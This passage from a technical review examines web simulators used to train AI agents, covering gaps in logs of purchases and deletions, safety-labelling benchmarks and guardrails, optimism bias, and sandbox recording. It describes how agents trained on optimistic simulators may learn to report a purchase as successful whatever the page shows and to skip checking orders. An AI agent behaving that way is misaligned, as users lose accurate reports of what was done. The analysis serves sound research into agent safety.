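In WebGuard, a model misled by button text rated a click on "Checkout" as HIGH, although the click only opened the next step of a booking. In another case, a model rated ticking a box in a US passport application as LOW because the application as a whole was serious. The correct label was SAFE, because nothing happens until the user submits the form.

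A label based on the button alone can also understate what an action does. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), which proposes a defence for web agents against deceptive interfaces, notes that an action's consequence can depend on selected options, saved settings and the stage of the process. If a shop has already ticked "Deliver monthly" further up the page, an ordinary "Buy" button starts a subscription. The person or program assigning the label therefore needs the whole page and sometimes the pages before it.

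The request method shows what the browser sent, but not what the server did. The server's response code helps, but some sites return a success code along with an error message. A page may also save a draft or send visitor statistics just as the agent clicks, so an auditor who attributes every request to the click will overcount changes.

Comparing the pages before and after an action works best when the site confirms the result in words. Later pages in the same recording can fill in some of what is missing, for instance when a new order appears under "My orders". The auditor should compare pages before anyone cleans the log, while it still contains the transitions that left the page unchanged.

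### Checking the labels by hand

A person should check any transition that at least one of the three signals marks as a possible change. WebGuard shows how much work reliable labelling takes. Its annotators were trained and had to pass a test before starting. Each spent up to an hour on a live website looking for every action that changes something. They met any preconditions first, such as completing a form before recording the action that submits it. They carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise judge its risk, and could revise the label after seeing the result. Scale AI, a data-labelling company whose researchers worked on the project, says that three separate reviewers verified every action.

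WebGuard's counts are 1,564 SAFE actions (31.6%), 2,284 LOW (46.1%) and 1,108 HIGH (22.4%). These add up to 4,956, slightly more than the total of 4,939 given elsewhere in the paper. Because the annotators were looking for risky actions, the shares don't show how common such actions are in ordinary browsing. The annotators found an average of nearly six HIGH actions per site across 193 sites, and an auditor could check how many of these appear in a log that covers the same sites. WebGuard can't supply the missing transitions itself, because its annotators mostly avoided carrying out the actions and so couldn't record the resulting pages.

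Language models could label a log far more cheaply, but the frontier models that WebGuard tested did poorly. The paper puts their accuracy below 60% and gives GPT-4o the highest average, 57.5%. However, OpenAI's o3 reached 68.1% on types of website held out of the training data, and its four scores in that input format average about 62% when weighted by test size. Missed risks matter more than overall accuracy for an audit, and GPT-4o recognised only about 40% of the HIGH actions on the held-out types of website. Training a small model on 1,982 labelled actions raised average accuracy to 80% and the share of HIGH actions it caught to 76%, although it caught only 67% on the held-out types.

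Nobody appears to have published scores for newer models on WebGuard's data, and current models may well do better. *OSGuard* (2026), a later test on different data that covers agents operating a computer, still found many errors. The most balanced model had an F1 score of 0.76 on unsafe actions, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. DeAction, an existing guardrail, was usually right when it called an action unsafe, but it caught only 21% of the unsafe actions. Its accuracy was 58% on OSGuard, compared with 84% on the benchmark its developers introduced with it.

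Even a fairly good labeller will produce mostly false alarms when destructive actions are rare. Suppose a log has 100,000 transitions, of which 100 are destructive. A labeller that catches 76% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others (the 5% is an assumption) will flag 76 destructive transitions and 4,995 harmless ones, so only 1.5% of its flags will be correct. A person has to check the flagged transitions before anyone uses them to count destructive actions, and should also check a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many the labeller missed.

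### What an empty sample can prove

Suppose that people label 3,000 random transitions and find no destructive ones. The true share p could still be above zero. The probability of finding none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a sample of 3,000 transitions contains no destructive actions, the upper limit on their rate is about 0.1%, so a log of a million transitions could still contain up to about 1,000 of them. This calculation assumes perfect labels. If the labeller catches only 76% of destructive actions, the limit rises to about 0.13%, or 1,300 in a million.

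Lowering the upper limit on the rate of destructive transitions to ten in a million would take a sample of about 300,000 transitions with no destructive ones. Checking them at a minute each would take 5,000 hours, compared with 50 hours for 3,000. Searching for button text is a quicker way to prove that destructive transitions exist, because each confirmed match adds to a minimum count. It cannot prove that there are none, because it misses buttons with unexpected names.

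The final report should give counts by kind of action and type of site. The rows could be purchases, deletions, cancellations and changes to account access, and the columns could be WebGuard's seven broad types of site (information, services, shopping, entertainment, travel, social and work). Each cell would show how many pages offered the action, how many times a collector took it, and how often the server accepted or refused it. Each cell also needs its sample size. If only 30 of the sampled transitions come from travel sites and none is destructive, the upper limit on the share of destructive transitions there is nearly 10%, which is too loose to support any conclusion about flight bookings.

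### Why a held-out test set inherits the gap

Developers usually test a simulator on transitions that they kept out of training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its data, but not whether the data was complete, because a test set taken from a log with no purchases has no purchases either.

WebWorld-Bench, the test that Xiao and colleagues built for WebWorld, has this problem. They generated its data with the same three-level collection process as the training set, to keep the two similar, and kept the test data separate. The benchmark has nine dimensions:

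- consistency over recordings longer than ten steps
- large page changes
- small changes, such as an opened menu or a ticked box
- work across several pages or tabs
- output in four formats: XML, HTML, Markdown and Playwright
- descriptions of changes in plain language

None of these nine separates actions by what they do on the server, so a simulator could do well on all of them without having to predict a completed payment.

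GPT-4o judges the predictions using two scores. For the Factuality Score, it compares the predicted page with the real next page and gives 1.0 if the action's main effect is clearly present, 0.7 if mostly present, 0.4 if largely wrong, and 0 if absent. For the Web Turing Score, it sees both pages without being told which is real and picks the more believable one. This score rewards realism, so an invented order confirmation could beat a genuine error message.

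On factuality, WebWorld-32B averaged 71.0 and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 71.3, which Xiao and colleagues describe as matching performance. The average would barely change if WebWorld failed on every destructive action. Suppose that such actions make up a share q of the test, and that the simulator averages a on the other transitions and b on the destructive ones. Its overall score is then

$$A=(1-q)\,a+q\,b$$

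Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is destructive (q = 1/1,000) and a simulator scores 71 on the others (a = 71). If it does equally well on destructive actions, its overall score is 71. If it gets all of them wrong (b = 0), its score is 70.929. The difference of about 0.07 points is less than a quarter of the gap between WebWorld-32B and Claude Opus 4.1. The choice of judge changes the score far more. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.1 as judge lowered the score of the smaller WebWorld-8B from 70.1 to 67.6.

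Failures on these actions would matter more in use, because a shopping agent reaches a payment far more often than a crawler does. If a shopping task takes about twelve steps and ends with a purchase, q is one in twelve. The same failure would then lower the score by about 6 points, and it would affect the last step of every task.

Gu and colleagues tested Dreamer-7B on 44 tasks from Mind2Web instead of on its own crawl. They marked the correct actions by hand, added 279 wrong alternatives, and checked whether the simulator's predictions led a scoring model to prefer the correct action. Dreamer-7B succeeded on 82.98% of the 141 pages tested and GPT-4o on 80.85%, a difference of three pages. The test counts a tie as correct, so a simulator whose predictions earned every action the same score would get 100%. Gu and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong actions were destructive.

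A better test would choose the kinds of action in advance, include enough examples of each, and score each kind separately. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for safety decisions. Its benchmark, SafeWebWorld, combines examples from existing sources with new scenarios written to fill missing combinations of risk and decision. One of its five risk categories covers unauthorised payments, subscriptions, changes to records and grants of access. The test set has 2,400 unsafe examples and 600 safe ones, and variants of the same scenario never appear in both training and test data. For each example, a model predicts what an action will do and decides whether the agent should carry it out, ask the user or stop.

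Human judges found 86.1% of 3,000 predictions from ten models plausible, but several of the models still made poor decisions, so a good average isn't enough. One, a version of the WebSynthesis simulator, blocked 99.9% of the actions it should have blocked and almost never let an unsafe action through, but it never correctly chose to ask the user. Hu and colleagues constructed the correct outcomes instead of recording them on websites, so their benchmark can test whether a model makes the right decision about a payment, but not whether it predicts the page a real shop would return. Testing that requires recordings of actual purchases and deletions, including some that the server refused.

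## What a simulator predicts for an action it has never seen

A simulator always produces a next page, even for a kind of click that its log doesn't contain. If an agent clicks "Delete account" and the developers never recorded a deletion, the next page depends on what the language model learned elsewhere. That page may well be right, but the log doesn't directly support it.

### What the training loss leaves open

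Developers train a simulator to maximise J, the average log-probability of the recorded next pages. Grouping the terms of J by situation shows what a missing transition does. Let x stand for everything the simulator receives before the action (the instruction, the pages and the earlier actions), a for the action, and s′ for a possible next page. Maximising J is then the same as minimising

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{x,a} d(x,a)\Big[-\sum_{s'} q(s'\mid x,a)\,\log P_\theta(s'\mid x,a)\Big]$$

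Here d(x,a) is the share of logged transitions with input x and action a, and q is the frequency of each next page after that pair. The part in square brackets is smallest when the simulator's probabilities equal the recorded frequencies. It is weighted by d(x,a), so the same error adds a thousand times as much to the loss for a pair that makes up 5% of the log as for one that makes up 0.005%. A pair that never occurs has a weight of zero, so the simulator can predict anything for it without changing the loss.

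Harrow Lane Books, the invented shop from the earlier example, could respond to a click on "Delete account" by closing the account at once, or by emailing the customer a link and keeping the account open until the customer follows it. The two versions of the shop look identical up to the click, so if no collector ever made it, they produce the same log, and no training method can tell them apart from that log alone. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about records of games and markets. Without further assumptions, a log cannot establish what an untaken action would have done.

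### The coverage ratio

How much a gap matters depends on how often an agent runs into it. The coverage ratio compares how often an agent that uses the simulator reaches a pair with how often the log contains it:

$$C(x,a)=\frac{d_{\text{agent}}(x,a)}{d_{\text{log}}(x,a)}$$

Let e(x,a) be the simulator's error on a pair, by any measure that is never negative. The average error that the agent meets is then

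$$\sum_{x,a} d_{\text{agent}}\,e=\sum_{x,a} d_{\text{log}}\,C\,e\;\le\;C_{\max}\sum_{x,a} d_{\text{log}}\,e$$

The sum on the right is the average error on data like the log, which a held-out test estimates. A good test score therefore implies low error on the agent's steps only if the largest ratio, C_max, is small. In the earlier shopping example, purchases make up 1 in 1,000 of the log's transitions and 1 in 12 of the agent's steps, so their ratio is about 83.

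If the log has no purchases, the denominator is zero and the ratio is unbounded. The inequality then sets no limit on the agent's error, however well the simulator does on the held-out test.

The ratio is unbounded almost everywhere if it is computed for exact pages and histories, because a long page with its whole history hardly ever occurs twice. Simulators still predict many new pages well, since they generalise from similar ones. The ratio is more informative when it compares kinds of action, such as opening a product page or pressing a final payment button. If the log lacks a kind of action, the simulator has to predict the result from other kinds of action or from its pretraining text. The prediction can be correct only if one of these happens to be a good guide.

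### Three sources of the default prediction

One source is the underlying language model's pre-training text. Few of the pages shown after a deletion are public, so this text probably contains fewer of those pages than writing about deletions, such as help articles, terms of service, forum complaints and message templates in published source code. For "Delete account", the simulator might therefore predict a conventional confirmation, such as a notice that the account is permanently closed, an expression of regret and a link to sign in. It might equally predict a request for the password, because many help articles describe one. At Harrow Lane Books, the confirmation would be close to the true page. But the simulator could not infer from general text the shop's own rules, such as the loss of $18.40 in store credit, and it might invent a period in which the customer can reactivate the account,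 because some large services offer one.

Logged-out recordings link "Delete" mainly with cart items and search filters. When an agent deletes an account, the simulator may therefore predict the same settings page with one element missing, perhaps with an "Undo" link, while "Sign out" and "My orders" stay where they were. An agent that practised on this page would learn that deleting an account is a small, reversible change. Another likely prediction is a sign-in page, since that is what logged-out collectors get when they click on anything to do with accounts. This resembles the real page, which also has a sign-in link, but it lacks the notice that the account has been closed, so an agent can't tell a deleted account from an expired session.

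The bias towards success comes from the filters that discard unchanged pages and failed attempts. It leads the simulator to predict that the shop closes the account every time, even when the shop would refuse because a parcel is on its way. The instruction can add to this bias, because both WebWorld and WMA receive it as input. If the instruction is to close the account and get the store credit back, a simulator trained mostly on successful attempts may add a line saying that the $18.40 is being refunded to the customer's card, although the shop has no rule for such refunds.

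A filter of this kind distorts predictions even when the log does contain the action. Let p be the true share of attempts that a shop accepts, and suppose that the filters keep refused attempts only r times as often as accepted ones. The share of accepted attempts in the log is then

$$p_{\text{log}}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,r}$$

If the shop accepts 80% of attempts and the filters keep refusals at 1/25 the rate they keep successes (r = 0.04), the log shows 99% acceptance. A simulator that fits this log perfectly will predict a 99% chance of acceptance when the true chance is 80%.

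Heavy training on recordings probably makes the simulator follow the patterns in the log more closely, while pre-training probably has more influence when an action resembles nothing there. Xiao and colleagues took WebWorld's starting addresses from pre-training collections so that the recordings would match what the language model had already learned.

### A checkout that fails one time in five

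Suppose a customer of an online shop clicks "Place order" with a saved card. The table compares the shop's real behaviour with an optimistic simulator's predictions. The figures are invented.

| Result of the click | Real shop | Simulator | Sensible next step for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order accepted | 80% | 99% | Report the order number |
| Bank asks the customer to approve the payment | 10% | 0.5% | Ask the user to approve it, then check again |
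| Card declined | 8% | 0.4% | Tell the user and don't retry blindly |
| Item out of stock | 2% | 0.1% | Look for another seller |

An ordinary test, which compares one drawn prediction with one recorded result, would rate this optimistic simulator above an ideal one that draws its predictions at the shop's true rates. The optimistic simulator would match the recorded result 79.3% of the time. The ideal one would match it only 65.7% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.08² + 0.02²), because it often predicts a refusal when the shop accepted the order, and the other way round. The training loss, where lower is better, correctly favours the ideal simulator. Counting only the four results, it averages 0.69 for the ideal simulator and 1.12 for the optimistic one. But training would push the simulator towards the true rates only if the log held refusals in their true proportion.

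An agent that practises 1,000 purchases in this simulator sees about ten pages that aren't confirmations, whereas in the real shop it would see about 200. The agent gets almost no practice with bank approval requests, and may learn to report success after clicking "Place order", whatever the next page shows.

Training by reward can also remove good habits the agent already has. Suppose that opening "My orders" after paying reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 points for the extra step, and that discovering a failed order earns it 1 point. The average gain from checking is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 points in the real shop but 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04 points in the simulator, so the agent learns to skip the check when it trains in the simulator.

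An agent that uses the simulator only to look ahead makes a related mistake. Suppose it can either pay at once or first ask the user to check the card details, which would raise the real chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%. The simulator predicts about 99% in both cases. Asking therefore seems to add a delay with no benefit, so the agent pays at once. The error grows over longer plans. If a task needs five separate orders with independent results, and the agent pays at once each time, the predicted chance that all five succeed is 95%, but the real chance is 33%.

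The simulator may also omit the order from a page it generates a few steps later. A real purchase empties the cart, adds a line to "My orders", lowers the stock count and triggers a confirmation email. A simulator has no database to store these changes, so it has to infer them from its input each time it generates a page. WMA and DynaWeb's simulator see only the current page, so they could list the order under "My orders" only by chance.

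The order stays in WebWorld's longer input, but a log without completed purchases has no example of an order placed on one page and listed on another several steps later. WebWorld may have learned to carry cart items forward, since its collectors filled many carts, and it may do the same after an order. The agent would then see its purchase still in the cart and might buy it again. In that case, the simulator would have taught the agent to repeat purchases, which Chae and colleagues wanted simulators to prevent.

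### What the developers of web simulators observed

Xiao and colleagues confirm the direction of the bias but not its size. They list "overly optimistic outcomes that cater to the agent's action" among WebWorld's limitations and call this fault sycophancy. They say it may hinder the training of robust agents, and they recommend extra safety checks before anyone uses agents trained on WebWorld in high-stakes settings. They don't measure how often it happens or say whether it is worse for purchases than for other actions. They also don't trace it to the filters, so that link remains an inference. Chat models' general tendency to please their users could produce the same fault.

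Training on WebWorld's synthetic recordings also helps agents more on some kinds of site than others. An 8-billion-parameter agent improved by 3.6 points on WebArena's shopping tasks, 12.0 on GitLab (a site for software projects) and 18.3 on the Reddit-style forum. A 14-billion-parameter agent improved by 8.6, 17.3 and 14.7 points on the same sites. WMA showed a similar pattern. Its look-ahead raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate in the shop from 18.8% to 19.3%, the smallest gain on any of the five sites.

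Poor prediction of purchases might contribute to this, but the evidence is weak. Chae and colleagues suggest instead that shops are hard to simulate because different searches return so many different lists of products. The 8-billion-parameter agent also started with a higher score in the shop than on GitLab or the forum. Posting on a forum changes the server's state too, so missing state changes alone wouldn't explain why the agent improved so much there.

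### WMA's tests and error analysis

Chae and colleagues tested whether models could tell the true next page from a wrong one, using recordings of people carrying out 100 WebArena instructions. The wrong page came from the same recording and was the one whose text was most similar to the true page's. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 54.75%, far below people, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than guessing.

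With 100 examples, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test can't rank the models. The test was also hard because a model had to spot small differences between long texts. In a published example, the action adds a product to a wish list, and both options are long text outlines of the wish-list page. A model might expect the product to appear on the list and still miss the line that differs between the outlines. But a simulator has to get such lines right, because changes on the server produce differences like one added or missing item on a wish list.

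In another of their tests, models had to pick the correct action from ten candidates. Without seeing the resulting pages, they averaged 49% accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% to 73% when it also saw the true result of every candidate. Since agents rely on these results when they have them, a confident but wrong prediction of a payment page would probably mislead them.

After training WMA, Chae and colleagues had a person with a computer science background compare 50 of its wrong predictions on WebArena with the real pages. They sorted the errors into four kinds.

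| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 42% | The simulator lists a car-themed hoodie and a champagne cup on a shop page that doesn't offer them |
| Misunderstood functions | 26% | The agent types a new search without clearing the old text, and the simulator predicts the results the agent wanted |
| Correct but too general | 24% | The simulator predicts a layout with "various order-related functionalities" without naming any |
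| Other | 8% | The simulator skips ahead and describes a page several steps later |

In the search example, the simulator is slightly optimistic because it predicts what the agent meant to do instead of what it did. Its general answers resemble what one would expect from pre-training, which supplies the type of page but not its details. On a confirmation page, the equivalent of an invented product would be an invented order number or delivery date.

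All 50 predictions were known errors, so these shares don't show how often WMA was wrong. Only eight of the 50 came from the shop, and the published breakdown doesn't separate actions that changed data on the server. Elsewhere, Chae and colleagues roughly measured overall quality by splitting descriptions of real changes into sentences and using GPT-4o to judge how many each prediction covered. WMA covered 43.0% on sites from which it had training data, compared with 33.9% for GPT-4o without training as a simulator. The measure doesn't penalise false additions, so it doesn't show how often WMA invented confirmations.

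Mistakes also accumulate when a simulator works from its own predictions. Chae and colleagues found that this limited planning several steps ahead, so they had the simulator propose steps and the real environment carry them out. On a live site, this approach doesn't help with purchases, because the proposed purchases would actually be made.

### Actions nobody took in a board game

Ni and colleagues (October 2026) directly tested how language models predict the results of actions missing from a log. They used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players secretly write orders for armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and all orders take effect together. A computer program applies the rules exactly, so it can work out the result of orders that nobody gave. The log held about 940,000 transitions from human games. The researchers trained two small open models on 20,000 examples of different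 kinds and prompted two closed GPT-6 models, Luna and Sol, without further training.

To test actions never taken, one experiment replaced a player's recorded orders with alternatives, such as random legal orders or an order for every unit to stay put. Models had to predict the next board for both the recorded and the changed orders. When the change made no difference to the board, as was often the case, the trained 8-billion-parameter model still predicted a difference 59.6% of the time if it saw only that player's orders. Showing it the other players' orders as well reduced this to 29.4% and raised its score for predicting real differences from 44.3 to 77.3 out of 100. The GPT-6 models didn't benefit in the same way, partly because they gave different answers when asked the same question twice.

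Ni and colleagues then checked whether plans that work inside a model also work in the game. A fixed program played 500 games, each lasting ten phases, and succeeded if the player finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. The program played each game once under the real rules and once inside the model. The researchers then took the moves it had made inside the model and replayed them under the real rules.

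| Model and what it sees | Success inside the model | Success of the same moves in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model, one player's orders | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol, one player's orders | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model, all orders | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol, all orders | 41.0% | 41.4% |

The program succeeded in 65.0% of games when it played directly under the real rules. The drop from about 83% to about 40% exaggerates how much the models overestimate success, because a fixed list of moves can't be adjusted when opponents do something unexpected. Comparing 83% with 65% is fairer, since the same program chose its moves as it went along in both settings. By that comparison, the models still overestimate success by about 18 points.

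The models overestimated the success rate when they couldn't see the other players' orders and underestimated it when they could. The log included games regardless of who won, so a success filter can't explain the overestimate. A plausible reason is that the models underestimated how much the opponents would get in the way. A checkout also has hidden participants, such as the bank that approves or declines the card and other customers who may buy the last copy. A simulator that is given only the page and the click may therefore overestimate success even if its log has no success filter.

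The gap in the data is wider on the web than in Diplomacy, because the missing Diplomacy orders were new combinations of common moves, whereas a web log may lack payments altogether. But the web is easier to predict in one respect, since a shop can respond to "Place order" in far fewer ways than six opponents can respond to an attack.

Optimistic simulators can still be useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained a small agent on 1,000 successful real games, and it succeeded in 47.5% of its games. Adding 1,000 games played inside a model raised this to 53.5%, almost as much as adding 1,000 real ones (54.0%). The simulated games helped even though the model had judged 72.5% of its games successful, compared with 62.9% under the real rules. An agent may learn a lot about navigating shops from a simulator that is wrong about payments, as long as it doesn't learn how to handle payments there.

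### Optimism bias in robot simulators

The term "optimism bias" has a precise definition in robotics, where simulators generate video of what a robot's movements will do. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, define it as the probability that a simulator shows success when the action really leads to failure:

$$\mathrm{OB}=P(\text{simulator shows success}\mid\text{the real action fails})$$

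One study of video simulators altered successful movements in six ways that should cause failure, such as gripping too weakly, letting go too early or tilting the wrist. It then used vision-language models to check whether the generated videos showed the failures. The models' judgments matched expert labels more than 85% of the time. Across 12 versions of leading simulators, the videos showed between 12.8% and 87.2% of the failures, and nine of the 12 versions showed fewer than half.

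One comparison approximates the effect of keeping only successes in the training data. Yang and colleagues tested the smaller of two versions of DreamDojo, a robot simulator, before and after further training on recordings of a humanoid robot, which were mainly of successes. The share of its videos of normal tasks that completed the task rose from 14% to 92%, but the share of failures it preserved fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. A developer who looked only at normal tasks would have missed that decline. The larger version preserved 12.8% of failures both before and after the training, so greater size didn't remove the bias.

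The scores are close to multiples of 1/39, which suggests only about 39 test cases per simulator. The fall from 48.7% to 23.1% would then be from 19 cases to nine. Wan 2.1, which scored highest, had produced poor and physically implausible videos in an earlier pilot study, so it may have preserved failures partly because it seldom showed a recognisable success. The pilot's figures for optimism bias differ between the text and the table, so the main results are safer to rely on.

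When a robot grips too weakly, the simulator's input includes the cause of the failure, but a web page often shows nothing before a bank declines a card. Even the ideal simulator of the invented checkout would show success in 80% of the cases in which the shop refuses, because it can't tell these cases apart from the others. This measure would make it look heavily biased, although it is as accurate as its input allows. The measure is fair for a web simulator only when the page contains the reason for the refusal, such as an expired card or a notice that the shop won't close accounts with parcels in transit. In other cases, a tester should compare the simulator's rate of refusals with the real one.

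### Why the usual result may still come out right

One reason to worry less about the gap is that a simulator also draws on its general pretraining, which made Gu and colleagues optimistic about simulators. Websites follow strong conventions, partly because many shops run on the same software, and a confirmation page is among the most predictable pages on the web. A simulator with no purchases in its log could still predict an order number, a thank-you message and an estimated delivery date.

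WebWorld's test results partly support this view. Xiao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the same prediction tasks as WebWorld without training it on their recordings. It scored 70.3 for factual accuracy, while WebWorld's largest version scored 71.0. Claude Opus 4.1 did better than WebWorld on long recordings (82.9 against 77.0). If general models can predict ordinary page changes this well without training on the log, a particular action missing from the log may matter less than the coverage ratio suggests. General models have also improved considerably between generations. GPT-4o, one of the models that did poorly on WMA's next-page test, scored 59.5 on WebWorld's tasks.

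Ni and colleagues found a similar benefit when they compared a pre-trained model with one of the same design that started from random weights. After training on 20,000 transitions, the pre-trained model scored 43.9 on actions never taken and the other scored 22.1. After 320,000 transitions, the scores were 47.1 and 44.1. Pre-training helped most when examples were scarce, as they are for purchases and deletions.

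These results support a claim only about the most common outcome. In the invented checkout, a simulator that always predicts the usual page is right 80% of the time, but the other outcomes are harder to predict. Help articles explain that banks decline cards, but they seldom give the rate, which varies with the shop, the card and the country. Text from the open web also can't reveal a shop's private rules or help a simulator keep track, five pages later, of the fact that the cart should be empty. Models that are familiar with such pages can still misjudge them. In WebGuard's tests, models overlooked many high-risk actions.

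A model may also be able to describe refusals that it rarely predicts. If asked what could go wrong at a checkout, a chat model will give a sensible list, with declined cards near the top. But a simulator that has to write a single next page will tend to write the most typical one, so refusals may be missing from the practice pages an agent sees. Sampling several predictions for each click would show whether refusals appear at roughly the right rate.

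### A test that would settle the question

The evidence so far is indirect. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Chae and colleagues report separate scores for purchases or deletions. SafeWebWorld, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, covers payments but uses constructed outcomes. A direct test would need a self-hosted site that researchers can reset, so that they can repeatedly place the same order or delete the same account and record what happens.

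The researchers would choose kinds of action, such as paying, cancelling an order and closing an account. For each, they would set up the server in several ways, with a valid card, an expired card, a card that the simulated bank declines, an item that has just sold out, and a parcel in transit. They would carry out the action in every condition and keep the resulting pages. Simulators that hadn't trained on the site would then predict the page after each click many times from the same input. To estimate a refusal rate near 20% to within five percentage points, the researchers would need about 250 independent attempts for each kind of action.

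They should score four things separately:

- whether the simulator's most frequent prediction matches the most frequent real result
- whether it predicts a refusal when the page shows the reason for one
- whether its refusals are about as common as the real ones when the reason is hidden
- whether the purchase or deletion is still reflected on relevant pages five and ten steps later

The test should also include harmless clicks on the same site that change about as much of the page as a payment does, such as saving a display preference or opening an order's details. Without them, the simulator might score poorly on payments only because the site was unfamiliar.

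The most direct test of the gap compares two copies of one simulator, identical except that one also trained on destructive transitions from other sites that can be reset. If the added transitions improve predictions for payments and deletions but hardly change those for harmless clicks, the gap was causing the errors. If both copies do well, pre-training had already filled the gap. If both do badly, the more likely cause is the hidden state, and more recordings of the same kind would not help much. The test should also include a large general model trained on no recordings, to show how much a developer gains by collecting destructive transitions.

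## Recording destructive actions in websites that can be reset

A sandbox removes the main reason for banning destructive actions when collecting data on live sites. An order in a self-hosted shop charges nobody, and restoring the site brings back a deleted account. Researchers can also return to the same page with the same server data and try a different action, which is impossible on a live site.

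### The procedure

Suppose that Harrow Lane Books, the invented shop from the earlier examples, runs as a sandbox. A researcher could record the deletion of an account, and the alternatives to it, as follows:

1. Put the server into a chosen condition, here a logged-in test customer with $18.40 in store credit and no parcel on its way. Save the state of the whole site as a snapshot.
2. Open the account settings and tick the confirmation box. Save the page, along with the pages and actions that led to it.
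3. Click "Delete account".
4. Wait for the server to finish. Save the new page, the browser's requests, the server's replies and every database row that changed.
5. Visit the pages that should now differ, such as "My orders" and the result of signing in with the old password, and save them. Also save a page that should not differ, such as a product page.
6. Restore the snapshot, return to the account settings, and check that the page and the database match the saved versions.
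7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with another action on the same page, such as leaving through "My orders" or clicking the button with the box unticked.
8. Change one fact on the server, for instance by putting a parcel in transit, save a new snapshot, and repeat from step 2.

*Returning to Development States* (2026), a study of coding agents, traces the idea to Go-Explore, an algorithm for Atari games that saves promising states and returns to them to explore further. The study suggests that restoring a full environment matters more when progress is held in databases and running services. That is plausible for a shop, but the experiments covered only five coding tasks. The study also warns that an agent resuming from a saved state may not understand how that state was reached. A simulator that receives only the page has the same problem, so step 2 also saves the history.

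A snapshot has to contain more than the database. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) divides a site's changeable data into databases and users' files, which the system must preserve exactly; caches and search indexes, which it may rebuild; and temporary connections, which it creates afresh. An incomplete snapshot would produce false transitions. For example, if the researcher restored the database but not the login session, the customer's account would exist again while the browser still showed a signed-out page.

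The common tools each save only part of a website's state. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), a file-system snapshot takes 10 to 100 milliseconds but omits the memory of running programs. A snapshot of a Firecracker virtual machine, a lightweight simulated computer, takes 0.2 to 2 seconds and saves that memory but omits the file system. Resetting a shop that holds some sessions or carts in memory requires both the memory and the file system.

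The researcher must also avoid restoring the website too early. An order can start work that continues after the confirmation page appears, such as charging the card or updating the stock. If that work finishes in the restored copy, the next recording may begin with an order left over from the previous one. Yan and colleagues ran 100 stress tests in which their system switched between versions while requests were still in progress. Switching immediately mixed data from the two versions every time. When the system first blocked new requests and let the unfinished ones complete, no mixing occurred.

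Restoring the shop can't recall an email that has left the sandbox or reverse a charge at an outside bank. The researcher therefore needs a simulated bank and mail server, and should save their state with the shop's. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agent state, similarly saves local and remote state as one version, at a chosen point between two of the agent's actions.

The check in step 6 is necessary because fast restoration has had little testing on destructive actions. Agents scored higher in Yan and colleagues' system than in ordinary Docker containers, the usual way to run these sites, in all 12 comparisons of models and benchmarks. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that their system preserves how the sites behave, but if the two setups behaved identically, Docker should have scored higher in some comparisons by chance. Fewer timeouts in the faster system might explain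 the difference. Yan and colleagues measured the overhead of saving data outside the database on a task that changes nothing on the site, and they call for tests with more kinds of changes.

The researcher should find buttons by their text rather than by their number in the accessibility tree. Chae and colleagues found that element numbers could change when a browser reloaded the same page, which caused many errors when their agent carried out action sequences it had found by searching.

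The researcher can see from the changed database rows whether the server accepted the action, while an auditor of a live-site log has to infer this. The pages from step 5 provide examples of delayed effects, such as an order that appears under "My orders" several steps after the purchase.

### Several outcomes from one page

A log from a live site usually keeps one action for each page the collector visits. In a sandbox, a page with K actions and M server conditions can give K × M transitions. For example, a checkout page might offer three actions (place the order, change the card, leave), and the researcher might prepare five conditions (a valid card, a declined card, a card that needs the bank's approval, a sold-out item and a failing server). That page then gives 15 transitions, including a confirmation, a cancelled checkout, three ways the order can stall and a server error.

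These transitions are also easier to learn from than 15 unrelated ones. If two recordings start from the same page and server state, any difference between their results comes from the action, apart from random variation. If they share the page and the action instead, the difference comes from the server data the researcher changed. A simulator can therefore learn what a click does as well as which page tends to follow it.

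*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* obtained several actions from the same page without restoring the site. It used recordings from Go-Browse, a system in which agents explore the sites of WebArena. Each recording follows a single path, but different recordings sometimes pass through the same page. The paper treated pages with identical accessibility trees as one page and collected every action recorded there. This gave 7,730 pages with several recorded actions and 30,920 training pairs, from 2,839 recordings.

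For each held-out pair, the simulator describes the result of one action, and another language model uses only this description to choose between the true next page and one that a different action produced. This second model chose correctly 80.8% of the time with the trained simulator's descriptions, 74.5% with Dreamer-7B's and 70.2% with those of the 8-billion-parameter WebWorld. Guessing would give 50%. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4o completed 36 of 165 tasks (21.8%) when it ranked five candidate actions without predictions and 47 (28.5%) when it also saw the simulator's predictions.

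In one example, the agent opens a drop-down list of forums on a page for writing a post, and the model should predict that the list expands. Dreamer-7B instead predicted that the agent would submit the form, which would change data on the server, and that the site might confirm the new post. Recordings of both opening the list and submitting the form from the same page would directly correct this error.

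Restoring a site works better for recording deletions than merging recordings does. If an agent deletes a wish list and nobody resets the site, the page with that list is gone, so no later recording can show what "Cancel" would have done there. Two pages with the same tree may also have different server states, such as whether a parcel is in transit, and merging treats them as one. These problems are inferred from the method, but the researchers do acknowledge that their data doesn't include every possible action from each page.

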